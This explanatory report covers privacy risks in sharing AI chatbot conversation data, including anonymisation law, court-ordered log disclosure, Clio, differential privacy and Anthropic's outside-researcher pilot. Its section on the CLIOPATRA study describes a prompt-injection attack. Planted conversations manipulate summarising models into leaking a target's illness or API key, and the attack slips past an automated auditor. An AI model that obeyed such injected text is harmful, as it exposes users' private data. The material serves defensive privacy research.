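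The detector found personal details in over 70% of users' queries. It found them in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code, where people may paste in a document without thinking about what it contains. Almost 15% of queries touched on sensitive topics, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that this kind of detector is not built to find.

The 70% figure is far higher than the share of people a reader could identify, because the detector counted the names of organisations and fictional characters and mistook some computer code for web addresses. Tamkin and colleagues applied a narrower test to raw Claude conversations and got about 10%.

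Some of the detector's mistakes still pointed to real risks. The strings it labelled as international bank account numbers were all something else, mostly access tokens for online services, which a stranger might be able to use. One string labelled as a passport number was a real passport number.

The researchers checked 20 conversations that GPT-4 had assigned to each sensitive topic and found that the labels they kept were right 87% of the time on average. They did not check how many sensitive conversations GPT-4 had missed, so the true share of sensitive conversations in WildChat could be higher than reported. The share in ordinary traffic could be lower, because WildChat's anonymity probably attracted such conversations.

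Before publishing, Mireshghallah and colleagues told WildChat's maintainers about the sensitive examples they had found, but they do not report a response. Even if the maintainers deleted the examples quickly, copies that other people had already downloaded would remain. The ICO warns that it is almost impossible to take back data after a public release.

### People who never agreed

Ruth accepted the terms of the service she used, but Tom did not, and he may never learn that the conversation exists. Even if a dataset's publisher removed every detail about Ruth, the phrase "a vet in Harrowmere who has been drinking since his divorce" would still identify Tom.

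Many WildChat conversations include details about people other than the user. *Trust No Bot* gives examples with the names changed, including a recommendation letter that lists a student's marks, a business email about the price someone had accepted, and a complaint about a girlfriend's video. Even if the service clearly asked for the user's consent, that consent doesn't settle whether publishing these conversations is fair to the other people in them.

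European law treats the third party's interests separately. Under the EDPB draft, one piece of information can be part of several people's records, and a dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it. If one colleague mentioned in a conversation is identifiable, a dataset of a million conversations can therefore count as personal data, unless the publisher separately handles the part that identifies them.

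The board took the same view of web searches. An EU competition law requires Google to share search data with rival search engines, and the European Commission asked the board to comment on its plans for this. The board's chair, Talus (2026), stressed that the required anonymisation covers only the person who typed the search. Data protection law still applies in full to anyone else whose details appear in the search.

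If a publisher left out every conversation that discusses another private person, the dataset would lose much of the advice people seek about partners, parents and colleagues. Safety researchers especially want to study these conversations.

### Two legal tests

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data, so a developer that can show its data are anonymous may share them much more freely. Under the EDPB draft, the test is whether anyone could identify a person by "means reasonably likely to be used", considering cost, time and technology, and the draft lists three criteria for checking this. The ICO's "motivated intruder" test is whether a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone could do so. The table applies both tests to Ruth's message after software has deleted the names.

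| Test | Question | Ruth's message |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation (EDPB) | Does any combination of details belong to only one person? | Fails: she is the only vet in Harrowmere with multiple sclerosis |
| No Linkage (EDPB) | Can someone match the details to other information about the same person? | Fails: the practice's website lists its partners |
| No Inference (EDPB) | Can someone learn something about a particular person that could affect them and is not general knowledge? | Fails: a reader learns of Ruth's illness and Tom's drinking |
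| Motivated intruder (ICO) | Could someone identify a person with the internet, public records and a few enquiries? | Fails: one question to a neighbour is enough |

Data that meet all three EDPB criteria count as anonymous. Data that fail one are not automatically personal data, but the publisher must then check whether the failure lets someone single out an individual, as it does here. A message from a nurse in London with diabetes would probably pass if it contained no other details, because many people fit that description. The ICO accepts that an educated guess about someone's identity does not count as identification.

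The more details a conversation contains, the fewer people it is likely to match, so long conversations are harder to anonymise than short ones. Linking conversations from the same person also makes them harder to anonymise. For example, WildChat's hashed IP addresses let a reader combine a job mentioned in one conversation with a town mentioned in another.

Under the ICO's test, a publisher has to assume that somebody would try to identify Ruth, such as an estranged partner, a stalker or a journalist. The EDPB cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to look, because a lack of motivation is hard to prove and can change. It also expects AI agents to make identification faster and cheaper, so data that are anonymous today may not stay anonymous.

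Under the EDPB draft, the same records can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another that holds more information. The ICO says a publisher that controls access may be able to include more detail. Ruth's message would not be anonymous in either case, because a researcher who read it in a locked room could still remember it and look up the practice at home. A contract that forbids this helps, but the EDPB does not treat it as equivalent to a legal ban and wants contracts used only to supplement technical protection.

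Both tests may still change. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the EDPB adopted its draft on 7 July 2026 to update a 2014 opinion and accepted comments until 30 October. The ICO has been reviewing its guidance since a new UK data law took effect in June 2025.

### Whether a public link is consent

In the summer of 2025, conversations with ChatGPT began to appear in Google's search results. Users had created links to share them and ticked a box that let search engines find them, though some probably hadn't understood what this meant. OpenAI soon withdrew the option. Weeks later, journalists found that search engines had also indexed hundreds of thousands of conversations with xAI's Grok, whose share button had created searchable pages without a clear warning.

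Some of these users chose to publish their conversations where anyone could read them. But a person who sends a link to a friend has chosen only that friend as the audience and, unlike WildChat's users, has not agreed to take part in research. Although an ethics board judged the ShareChat research acceptable, its approval is not consent from the users.

Data protection law also covers personal data that is already public. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, apply the GDPR to the collection of personal data from public websites. They concern companies that gather training data, so they don't settle how the GDPR applies to academic research. Their advice is still useful to anyone building a dataset from links, and includes collecting only what the purpose requires, leaving out sites that clearly oppose scraping, and telling people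 about the collection unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

Researchers who use shared conversations should also avoid quoting them word for word, because searching for a distinctive sentence can lead to the original page. The conversations in ShareChat came from the Internet Archive, which can keep a copy after the user deletes the link.

### When a court orders disclosure

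A court can force a developer to hand over conversations that the developer would never publish. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products. In 2025 the courts combined a dozen similar cases before Sidney Stein, a judge in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The news publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles.

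OpenAI and the publishers first argued about how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. According to OpenAI, the publishers proposed 1.4 billion in May 2025 and later asked for 120 million. They eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, and the company spent months removing personal details from those conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024 and include none from business, education or API customers.

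OpenAI and the publishers then disagreed about who would search the sample. OpenAI offered to look for conversations related to the publishers' articles and hand over only those. The publishers wanted all 20 million conversations. In an *Order* of 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang sided with the publishers, finding that OpenAI had not explained why users needed more protection than they already had from its "exhaustive de-identification" and a protective order restricting use of the evidence. Wang also cited a case in which Anthropic had to give music publishers a sample of five million records.

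OpenAI objected that, by the publishers' own estimate, only 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations (0.001% to 0.006%) would be relevant. It argued that the rest would expose the private lives of people who had nothing to do with the case. It cited a 2010 appeal ruling that had blocked the release of irrelevant wiretapped conversations despite a protective order. It also said that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so the court in Anthropic's case had never weighed users' privacy.

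The publishers replied that negotiating search terms would reveal their legal strategy. They also had a statistical reason to want the full set of conversations, whether or not they relied on it. If they received only the conversations that OpenAI's search found, they couldn't tell how many copied passages it had missed. Safety researchers face the same problem when a developer shows them only the failures its own classifier flagged.

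Stein upheld the disclosure on 5 January 2026 (National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it began using a filter to block copied text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and hiding its ability to search them (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*).

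OpenAI has since used the 20 million conversations in its defence. In a brief of 23 October 2026, it said its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in them, or about one per 830,000 conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The figure depends on what the expert counted as a reproduction and doesn't cover close paraphrases. The rate could also be higher in the 88 million older logs, because the filter was not yet blocking copies then. In early November, Stein had not yet decided whether training on the publishers' articles was lawful.

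The logs went to the parties in the case under a protective order. The public learned a handful of numbers from them, and outside safety researchers got no access.

### Privacy reasons and commercial ones

Critics doubted that privacy was OpenAI's main concern. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law that a company that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with" (*OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*). The criticism has some merit, but keeping less data would leave safety researchers with fewer conversations to study. And a company's privacy argument can be correct even if its motive for making it is commercial.

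If everyone mentioned in the conversations had agreed to publication, the risk to Ruth and Tom would no longer be an objection, but the developer might still refuse for commercial reasons. The data could show competitors who its customers are, give evidence to people suing it, or reveal embarrassing faults in its model.

Privacy is a strong reason to withhold the raw text of conversations but a weak reason to withhold a total. Nobody could be identified from the number 24, or from a count of the replies in which a model lied about its work. A developer that cites privacy to withhold such a count should have to explain who would be exposed by it.

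Governments can override commercial objections, as the EU did when it required Google to share search data with competitors, but privacy is harder for them to deal with. The EDPB accepted a plan that relied partly on contracts to protect click data that the board considered highly unique. A lawyer argued that this contradicted the board's own guidance (Rijo, 2026, in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*). Talus warned that the measures might not be enough to make data anonymous in other settings.

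Outsiders need more raw conversations to check whether a developer's grader recognises the faults it is meant to count, and to look for faults the developer never asked about. The public conversations in WildChat are only a rough substitute for private traffic. Secrecy can also harm the users it is supposed to protect if a model gives dangerous advice to people in crisis.

People could lose their jobs or relationships if their raw conversations leaked, and nobody could undo the leak. Fear of exposure would also change what people write. If users stopped asking about illness, debt or abuse, the models would be less useful to them, and researchers would lose some of the conversations they most need.

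These arguments are strongest against open publication. The GDPR allows research on personal data under certain conditions, and in 2026 the EDPB issued draft guidelines on how to do it (Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*). So a developer might be able to let a few researchers study Ruth's message under strict controls without having to claim it is anonymous.

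## How private aggregate summaries are

A developer can publish descriptions of groups of conversations without releasing Ruth's message, but a description could still reveal her illness. One way to guard against this is to combine several safeguards and test whether private details get through. Another is to add random noise to the results in a way that provably limits how much any one conversation can affect them.

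Anthropic chose the first approach, using Clio's four privacy layers, because Tamkin and colleagues found formal guarantees hard to apply to written descriptions. Adding one conversation to a collection raises a count by at most one, so the noise needed to hide the change is easy to calculate. Changes to a written description have no such limit, because a single unusual conversation could add a word that identifies its author.

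The team's privacy test in 2024 shows only how the safeguards perform on ordinary Claude conversations, which presumably nobody had written to defeat them.

### An attack with planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA*, a March 2026 paper later accepted by the machine learning conference NeurIPS, tests an attack that exploits the aggregation threshold meant to protect the target. The attacker plants just under the minimum number of conversations on the target's subject, so the cluster is kept only if the target's conversation joins it. The planted text also manipulates the models that write the summaries into including the target's details in the published description, a technique called prompt injection.

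The researchers gave the attacker several advantages:

- The attacker knows the target's age, sex and one symptom, and has a list of 47 diseases that includes the right one.
- The attacker knows which models Clio uses and how large a cluster must be.
- The target's conversation is always in the sample.
- The attacker can open enough accounts to plant the conversations, and can read the published descriptions.

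The researchers built a local copy of Clio instead of attacking Anthropic's live system. They had a model write 100 medical conversations about invented people and mixed each one with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker then tried to find out which disease each invented person had had, and gave no answer when the published descriptions did not reveal it.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Targets for which the attacker gave an answer | Answers that were right | Right answers when guessing from age, sex and symptom, same targets |
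|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% | 20.0% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% | 15.8% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% | 23.5% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 65%" comes from Qwen, a family of open-weight models. Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude, and with Claude the attack produced an answer for only 17 of the 100 targets. All 17 were right, although a sample that small is compatible with a true accuracy of about 84%.

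An attack that produces a few reliable answers can do more harm than one that produces many doubtful ones. Someone who used this attack against Ruth would usually learn nothing, but they could be fairly sure that any answer they did get was true.

The attack succeeds less often in larger samples, because the planted conversations are less likely to end up in the same cluster as the target's. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the copy of Clio running on Claude produced an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000, and the answers were always correct.

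Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers used about 250,000 conversations per study, more than anyone has tested the attack on. Its clusters were also larger. The Stanford team's clusters of high-stakes tasks averaged 319 conversations, while the attack experiment aimed for an average of 50. Both differences would probably make the attack harder. But a promise of privacy applies to every user, so even a low success rate is a problem.

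Across the four model families, the researchers collected 163 cluster descriptions that revealed a target's disease. Clio's final safeguard, an automated auditor, flagged none of them and gave more than half the top score for privacy. The reasons in its output were that the descriptions contained no names or places and that the symptoms were common. That reasoning holds for a reader who knows nothing about the target, but not for one who already knows whom they are looking for and wants only to learn the disease.

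The summaries also contained private details before the attack began. When Claude summarised the 100 medical conversations, it included the person's disease in 49 summaries and their sex in 53. Clio's prompt tells the model to leave out names and other identifying details but does not mention illnesses. Anthropic's own 2026 privacy rules count learning of an identifiable person's serious medical condition as a harm, which weakens the argument that the safeguard worked as written.

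In another test, the researchers used 100 invented coding requests, each containing an API key, which works like a password for a software service. The attack recovered the key from 56 of them. Each request told the model to keep the key exactly as written, which probably made a leak more likely.

### Anthropic's position and the researchers' answer

The researchers reported the problem to Anthropic before publication. The company acknowledged the general risk, questioned whether the attack was feasible, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access to Clio.

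In August 2026 Anthropic published a privacy threat model, a document that sets out which attacks its releases should withstand. It lists four harms:

- linking a named person to their use of Claude
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning something about the members of a small, recognisable group
- linking an organisation to an activity it has not made public

The threat model assumes a determined outsider who knows how Clio works, has read everything published with the study, and uses public records and the most capable AI models. It does not specify how small a group must be to count as identifiable. Narrowing a cluster about swimming to twenty people is less serious than narrowing a cluster about advice on ending a relationship to the same number.

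Anthropic thinks an attacker could plant conversations, but that doing so would be far too difficult for what the attacker would gain. It publishes a study's sampling window only afterwards, so an outsider would not know when to plant them or what question the researchers were asking. Enough of them would also have to be sampled at random from a very large volume of traffic, form a cluster, and pass automated and human review.

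The argument that sampling makes this attack harder is strong. Suppose a study samples one conversation in every 1,000. The attacker would have to plant about 49,000 conversations to expect 49 in the sample, and the target's own conversation would have only a 0.1% chance of being included. If the attack then worked 2% of the time, as it did among 100,000 conversations, the chance of success against a particular person would be about 1 in 50,000.

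*CLIOPATRA* was revised after Anthropic published this reasoning, and the new version responds to it. It argues that opening Clio to outside researchers creates a new kind of attacker, a researcher or someone who knows one, who uses inside knowledge of a study to plant matching conversations. It also cites Anthropic's reports on misuse as evidence that malicious groups already send Claude enormous numbers of conversations. It argues that an audit should therefore assume a stronger attacker than seems practical today.

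Anthropic's threat model considers a dishonest researcher and a person who plants conversations, but not someone who is both. For example, Anthropic chose the sampling window for METR's study to include the release of a new Claude model. Anyone who knew of that plan in advance could have guessed roughly when to plant conversations. They would still have needed to plant a great many, and Anthropic's enforcement staff look for large numbers of accounts sending similar requests. Nobody has published a test of whether those staff would notice the planted conversations.

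### The Imperial College audit

Anthropic also commissioned the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to test the data from the pilot. It gave the lab the clusters, the threat model and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. The lab had two weeks to try to identify users or break the threat model in some other way.

According to Anthropic, the testers identified nobody and found no violation. They linked one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source project. When many unrelated people use the same tool, its distinctive wording can carry over into the description of their cluster. Anthropic did not count the link as a violation because the testers could not connect the project to any particular person or organisation.

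The company still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially" and to change how Clio writes descriptions so that they repeat distinctive wording less often. It also plans to try the testers' linking method on future releases before publishing them.

The Imperial team audited finished descriptions of real conversations, none of them planted. Their result is evidence that an outsider would struggle to identify people from this release, but they did not test how Clio handles planted conversations. *CLIOPATRA* shows that planted conversations can defeat all of Clio's layers in a small sample, but not that anyone's details leaked in the pilot.

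The Imperial result also depends on how good the testers were at finding leaks. In *CLIOPATRA*, the researchers knew each target's disease, so they could count every success and failure. Nobody knew how many leaks, if any, the pilot data contained, so the audit cannot show what share the testers would have found. A future audit could add invented users to the sample and measure how many of their secrets the testers recover.

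### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy does not depend on predicting what an attacker will try. Take two collections of conversations, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one contains a single extra conversation. *M* is the analysis, including its random noise, and *S* is any set of results it could produce. The analysis is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*:

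Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

The number ε is called the privacy budget, and smaller values protect people better. The number δ, often one in 100,000 or less, allows for results that exceed the e^ε limit.

Suppose 40 conversations in a sample, including Ruth's, are about hiding an illness at work. Without hers there would be 39. Before publishing the count, the developer adds a random whole number *k*, chosen with probability proportional to e^(−ε|*k*|). If ε is 1, the chance of publishing "43" is about 2.3% with Ruth's conversation and 0.85% without it, a ratio of e, or about 2.7. The two probabilities differ by at most this factor for any published number, so no result can be strong evidence that her conversation was in the sample.

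For someone who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that Ruth's conversation is in the data, the table shows the most that any published result could raise that estimate, ignoring δ.

| ε | Largest ratio, e^ε | Highest possible estimate after seeing the results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.04% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows. It holds even if the attacker wrote every other conversation in the sample, because the definition covers every possible *D*.

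Noise makes counts less accurate, especially for small groups. Its typical size (standard deviation) in this example is about 1.4/ε. At an ε of 0.1, that is about 14 conversations, which would make a count of 40 unreliable but hardly affect a count of 40,000.

A guarantee for one conversation is also weaker than a guarantee for one person. If Ruth has 20 conversations in the sample and ε is 0.1 for each, the limit for all 20 together is 20 × 0.1, or 2. Comparing two values of ε therefore requires checking whether each applies to a conversation or to a person.

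### How URANIA writes summaries from noisy keywords

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to extend this guarantee to written summaries. The system, developed at Google, adds all the noise before a model writes any text for publication.

1. A model summarises each conversation in a sentence, and software converts the sentence into an embedding, much as in Clio.
2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the centres of the clusters. Software then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, but never publishes these assignments.
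3. Software adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops any cluster that then falls below a minimum.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones.
5. A model writes a title and description for the cluster from those keywords alone.

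The fixed list needs protection too, since it could contain a revealing word. Liu and colleagues built it either with more noise or from public conversations in WildChat.

The last step needs no additional noise. Knop and Liu (2025) explain in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that anything computed only from a differentially private result is equally private. This also limits prompt injection. A planted conversation can influence its own embedding and five keywords, but the noise added earlier hides changes of that size, and the planted text never reaches the model that writes the description.

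Each step that uses the conversations takes up part of the privacy budget, and the parts add up. In the strictest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, clustering used an ε of 2, and the keyword counts, the cluster sizes and the keyword list used 1 each. They call this "high privacy", but the total of 5 could still raise a 1% suspicion to 60% in the worst case.

### How much detail the noise removes

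Liu and colleagues ran URANIA and a simplified version of Clio on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They measured what share of the topics in the simplified Clio's summaries also appeared in URANIA's.

| Setting | Total ε | Topics preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords but no noise | No limit | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% |

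Writing from keywords accounted for only about nine percentage points of the loss, so noise caused most of it. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 in the weakest privacy setting to about 300 in the strictest. With a small privacy budget, the private clustering method finds fewer centres and places some of them where there are no conversations. Liu and colleagues could not tell which subjects disappeared. Small ones seem most at risk, and these are often the ones safety researchers want to find.

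Even summaries that are kept can be too vague to use. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio-like system put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while URANIA put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The word "Russian" may not have been on its keyword list.

Models asked to compare the two sets of summaries nevertheless preferred URANIA's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because both sets averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored the summaries separately. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be more likely to notice the missing detail.

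Knop and Liu's own privacy test is not very informative either. They tried to work out from the summaries whether a particular medical conversation had been in a set of 100. The attack scored 0.53 against URANIA and 0.58 against the Clio-like system, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They present this as evidence that URANIA gives significantly stronger protection, but the attack barely worked on the unprotected Clio-like system, so it is a poor test of URANIA's protection.

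*CLIOPATRA* provides a harder test. With ε set to 25 for URANIA, the attacker was right between 15% and 51% of the time, depending on the models, compared with 100% against the copy of Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description, so the attacker could no longer trust it. With ε set to 50, the attacker was right between 58% and 100% of the time. Both values of ε are so large that the formal guarantee is almost meaningless, but URANIA at the smaller value still gave more protection than Clio's auditor. One of the paper's three authors, Peter Kairouz of Google, also helped to develop URANIA, so a replication by people with no stake in either system would be useful.

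Google has since tried to preserve more detail. *CALLIOPE* replaces private clustering with keyword counts across the whole collection. It adds noise to the counts and has a model propose topics from the keywords that remain. When the privacy budget is tight, fewer keywords remain and the topics become broader, but they still make sense. Running it on about a million short texts cost about $175, compared with $40 for URANIA. Like URANIA, it protects individual conversations but not all of a person's conversations together.

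### Noise in published studies

In November 2026 Google published *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), which used URANIA to analyse 2.1 million real Gemini conversations about generating or editing images. The paper reported about 800 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation, a far stricter privacy limit than any setting in the original URANIA tests.

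Random sampling is one way to reach such a small ε. If each conversation has a 1% chance of being sampled, and the analysis of the sample has an ε of 1, the overall ε is ln(1 + 0.01 × (e − 1)), or about 0.017. This resembles Anthropic's argument that an attacker can't count on a conversation being sampled, but here the noise also protects the conversations that are sampled.

The cluster titles in the Gemini study are surprisingly specific, such as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores". But Tucker-Ray and colleagues report that the noise made precise comparisons impossible for some measures, including prompt length. The study suggests that strong protection and useful detail can coexist when a collection is very large and many people do similar things, but it is less encouraging for research on rare failures.

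*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system for Google's Recorder app that releases noisy totals instead of written descriptions. A model sorts transcripts of recordings into categories inside secure hardware that Google's staff cannot look into. The totals have an ε of 1 for each user, not for each conversation. The noise protects them whatever question the model answers about a transcript, even one designed to single somebody out. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest using the same system to have a model grade the app's AI-written summaries, so a developer could use it to measure a misbehaviour rate.

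### Choosing protections for a release

Someone who publishes summaries can combine several protections, each with its own weakness.

| Protection | What it helps with | Where it fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher thresholds | Descriptions of a few real people | An attacker can fill a cluster with planted conversations | Rare topics disappear |
| Noise | Planted conversations and attackers with inside knowledge | A large ε, or many conversations from one person | Small counts become unreliable |
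| Delay | Outsiders who need to know when to plant conversations | Insiders, and attackers who plant conversations all the time | Results are older |
| Human review | Odd wording, recognisable organisations and badly described clusters | Details that mean something only to the attacker | Staff time |

Raising the minimum cluster size makes an attack with planted conversations harder. If the minimum rises from 50 conversations to 1,000, the attacker needs about 20 times as many planted conversations in the sample. Clio also writes each description from only 50 randomly chosen summaries in the cluster, so in a cluster of 1,000, the target's summary would have a 5% chance of being chosen.

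When a publisher hides categories that fall below a minimum size, readers can still work out how large some of them are from the published figures. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium. If the publisher hides the "high" category, a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation. Rounding the percentages or merging small categories would usually stop readers from working out the hidden number.

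For the pilot, Anthropic's staff read every cluster name and description and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended clusters in each study, for reasons that included privacy, quality and misuse. Anthropic found the process slow and expensive. Reviewers may also miss a deliberate leak. *CLIOPATRA* includes a version of the attack that produces harmless-looking descriptions, and with Claude it worked almost as often as the original attack. The researchers did not test this version on human reviewers.

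The best combination of privacy protections depends on what the developer wants to publish. Adding noise to a misbehaviour rate makes it only slightly less accurate if there are enough bad replies. With 200 bad replies in a million and an ε of 0.1, the noise would typically change the rate of 0.02% by about 0.0014 percentage points, which is no more than the uncertainty from sampling. With only five bad replies, the noise would typically be larger than the count itself, and the developer would need a larger sample or a larger ε. Written descriptions of unusual failures are much harder to protect, because the details that make them useful to a researcher can also identify the user.

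## How outside researchers get access to company data

Outside researchers can study private conversations with AI systems in several ways. A company can run the analysis for them or let them work in its offices, users can donate their own chats, and a law can sometimes require a company to share data. These routes differ in how much of the text researchers see and who can refuse them access.

### Anthropic's pilot, step by step

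The best-documented case is Anthropic's pilot with groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies by outsiders of an AI company's usage data. The partnerships began in February 2026, and Anthropic published the first results on 26 August.

Anthropic chose partners that had expertise its own team lacked and that it already knew and trusted to cope with the problems of a pilot. This was a practical way to start, but the pilot shows how Anthropic treats researchers it trusts, which may differ from how it would treat a critic it had never worked with.

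Each study then went through the same steps, which Anthropic describes in its appendix:

1. Anthropic sent the group a primer on what Clio can do and drafted a collaboration agreement.
2. The group proposed research questions, along with the facets and settings for the run. Anthropic's societal impacts team helped to put the questions in a form Clio could handle and looked for legal risks.
3. Anthropic ran the facets on WildChat. The group could check the answers against the public text and revise its questions one last time.
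4. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version by the standards they apply to the company's own research.
5. Anthropic ran the facets on about 250,000 conversations from April and May, drawing a separate sample for each group. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary Claude chats, and METR studied Claude Code.
6. Anthropic's staff read all the clusters, altered or removed some, and sent the rest to the group.
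7. The group had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first write-up, which Anthropic checked for accuracy.

Anthropic paid for all the runs and gave the groups credits for their WildChat trials when they needed them.

### What Anthropic could change

The agreements let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. It had no other say in what the groups concluded, and they could publish findings that embarrassed the company. A company could interpret "accuracy" broadly. In the pilot, Anthropic used it to request corrections to the groups' descriptions of Clio's method.

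Anthropic had more influence over the data. Its societal impacts team made the final decision about what to share and altered or removed the following proportions of the open-ended clusters.

| Group | Clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

In all three studies the affected clusters were larger than average, and in Stanford's they were more than twice the average size. The Oxford figures leave out one facet that Anthropic withheld completely, so Oxford lost more than the table shows. Anthropic told each group which clusters it had changed and gave a brief reason.

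Most clusters that described misuse stayed in the data. Anthropic changed those that described how users had got around its safeguards, because publishing a working method could help others copy it. This is a reasonable precaution, but it makes the data a poor source on how common different jailbreaks are. Where possible, a developer could replace the description with a vague title such as "attempts to bypass safeguards" and keep the count, which would hide the method without making the attempts look rarer.

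When an outside study finds rule-breaking, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its enforcement staff, as it does with its own research.

### What the three groups found

Only Stanford had a full write-up when Anthropic announced the results. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that the Stanford researchers analyzed 249,834 conversations using 17 facets. They wanted to know how much was at stake in the tasks people brought to Claude, how much control people kept, and where the collaboration had problems.

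In nearly three quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. Users were most likely to bring consequential work when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. As far as a transcript can show, they usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word.

Friction, such as Claude misunderstanding a request, was common. According to Anthropic's summary of the Stanford results, friction is often productive because it pushes people to clarify what they want and leads to better results. It is plausible from the transcripts that friction pushes people to clarify. Showing that it leads to better results would require a comparison with similar tasks that went smoothly, because people who keep working after a misunderstanding may care more about the result.

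The Oxford group studied how people feel while they use Claude, and its results were still preliminary in August. Users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. They tended to be intellectually engaged when its replies were eccentric, and satisfied when it gave plain help. The group also found that absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related to one another in much the same way as in a study of everyday web browsing.

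These links do not show that Claude's behaviour changed anyone's mood. Cheerful users may get warmer replies. Clio also has a model rate Claude's warmth and the user's mood from the same text, so a generally friendly tone could raise both ratings even if neither side had affected the other.

To find out how much time coding agents save, METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, then compared the estimate with how long the task took with Claude. Early results suggested that newer models save significantly more time than older ones. Claude's estimates also correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers.

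A correlation shows that Claude's estimates tend to be higher for longer tasks, but they could still all be too high. Suppose Claude estimates four hours for a task that would take two hours without AI, and the user finishes it with Claude in one. The task would appear to be four times as fast with AI when it was only twice as fast. If every estimate were double the true time, the comparison between models would still hold, as long as people gave the old and new models similar work.

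METR had not finished its analysis in August. On 23 November, its list of updates included no write-up of the study, although METR lists its research papers separately.

METR's proposal also resembled a Claude Code study that Anthropic had done itself. Anthropic put METR in touch with its economists and says that both teams' work improved. But the contact makes any agreement between the two studies slightly less convincing, because the teams may have adopted each other's assumptions.

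None of the groups set out to measure how often Claude deceives people or breaks its developer's rules, so the pilot does not show whether Anthropic would approve a study designed to count its model's most embarrassing faults.

### Why some questions gave misleading answers

Some questions that had worked in the WildChat trials produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. This can happen even if the model has the same error rates on both datasets. Suppose it finds every conversation about fiction but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. If 20% of WildChat conversations are about fiction, about 93% of the ones it flags will be correct. If only 2% of Claude conversations are about fiction, about half of the ones it flags will be wrong.

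With WildChat, a researcher could find such mistakes by reading the conversations. In the pilot, nobody outside Anthropic could read them, and the company's own researchers do not see the conversations behind a research run either. When staff reviewed Oxford's results, they strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had made one facet's descriptions misleading, so they dropped that facet. A mistake that produced believable descriptions would have been much harder to notice.

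Anthropic responded by writing guidance on how to interpret the clusters, and it is looking for better ways to develop questions in advance. The guidance helps readers be cautious, but they can't use it to identify the wrong answers. Testing each question on a small sample of real Claude conversations would be more useful. Anthropic's staff could label the sample, as the company arranged for its own study of emotional conversations. They could then report how often the model's answers were right without showing the text to anyone else.

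### Working inside the company

METR has since gained much more access to Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announces "employee-like access" for a METR team that will publish its own risk assessments. The stated aim is to narrow the gap between what Anthropic knows about its systems and what outside evaluators know.

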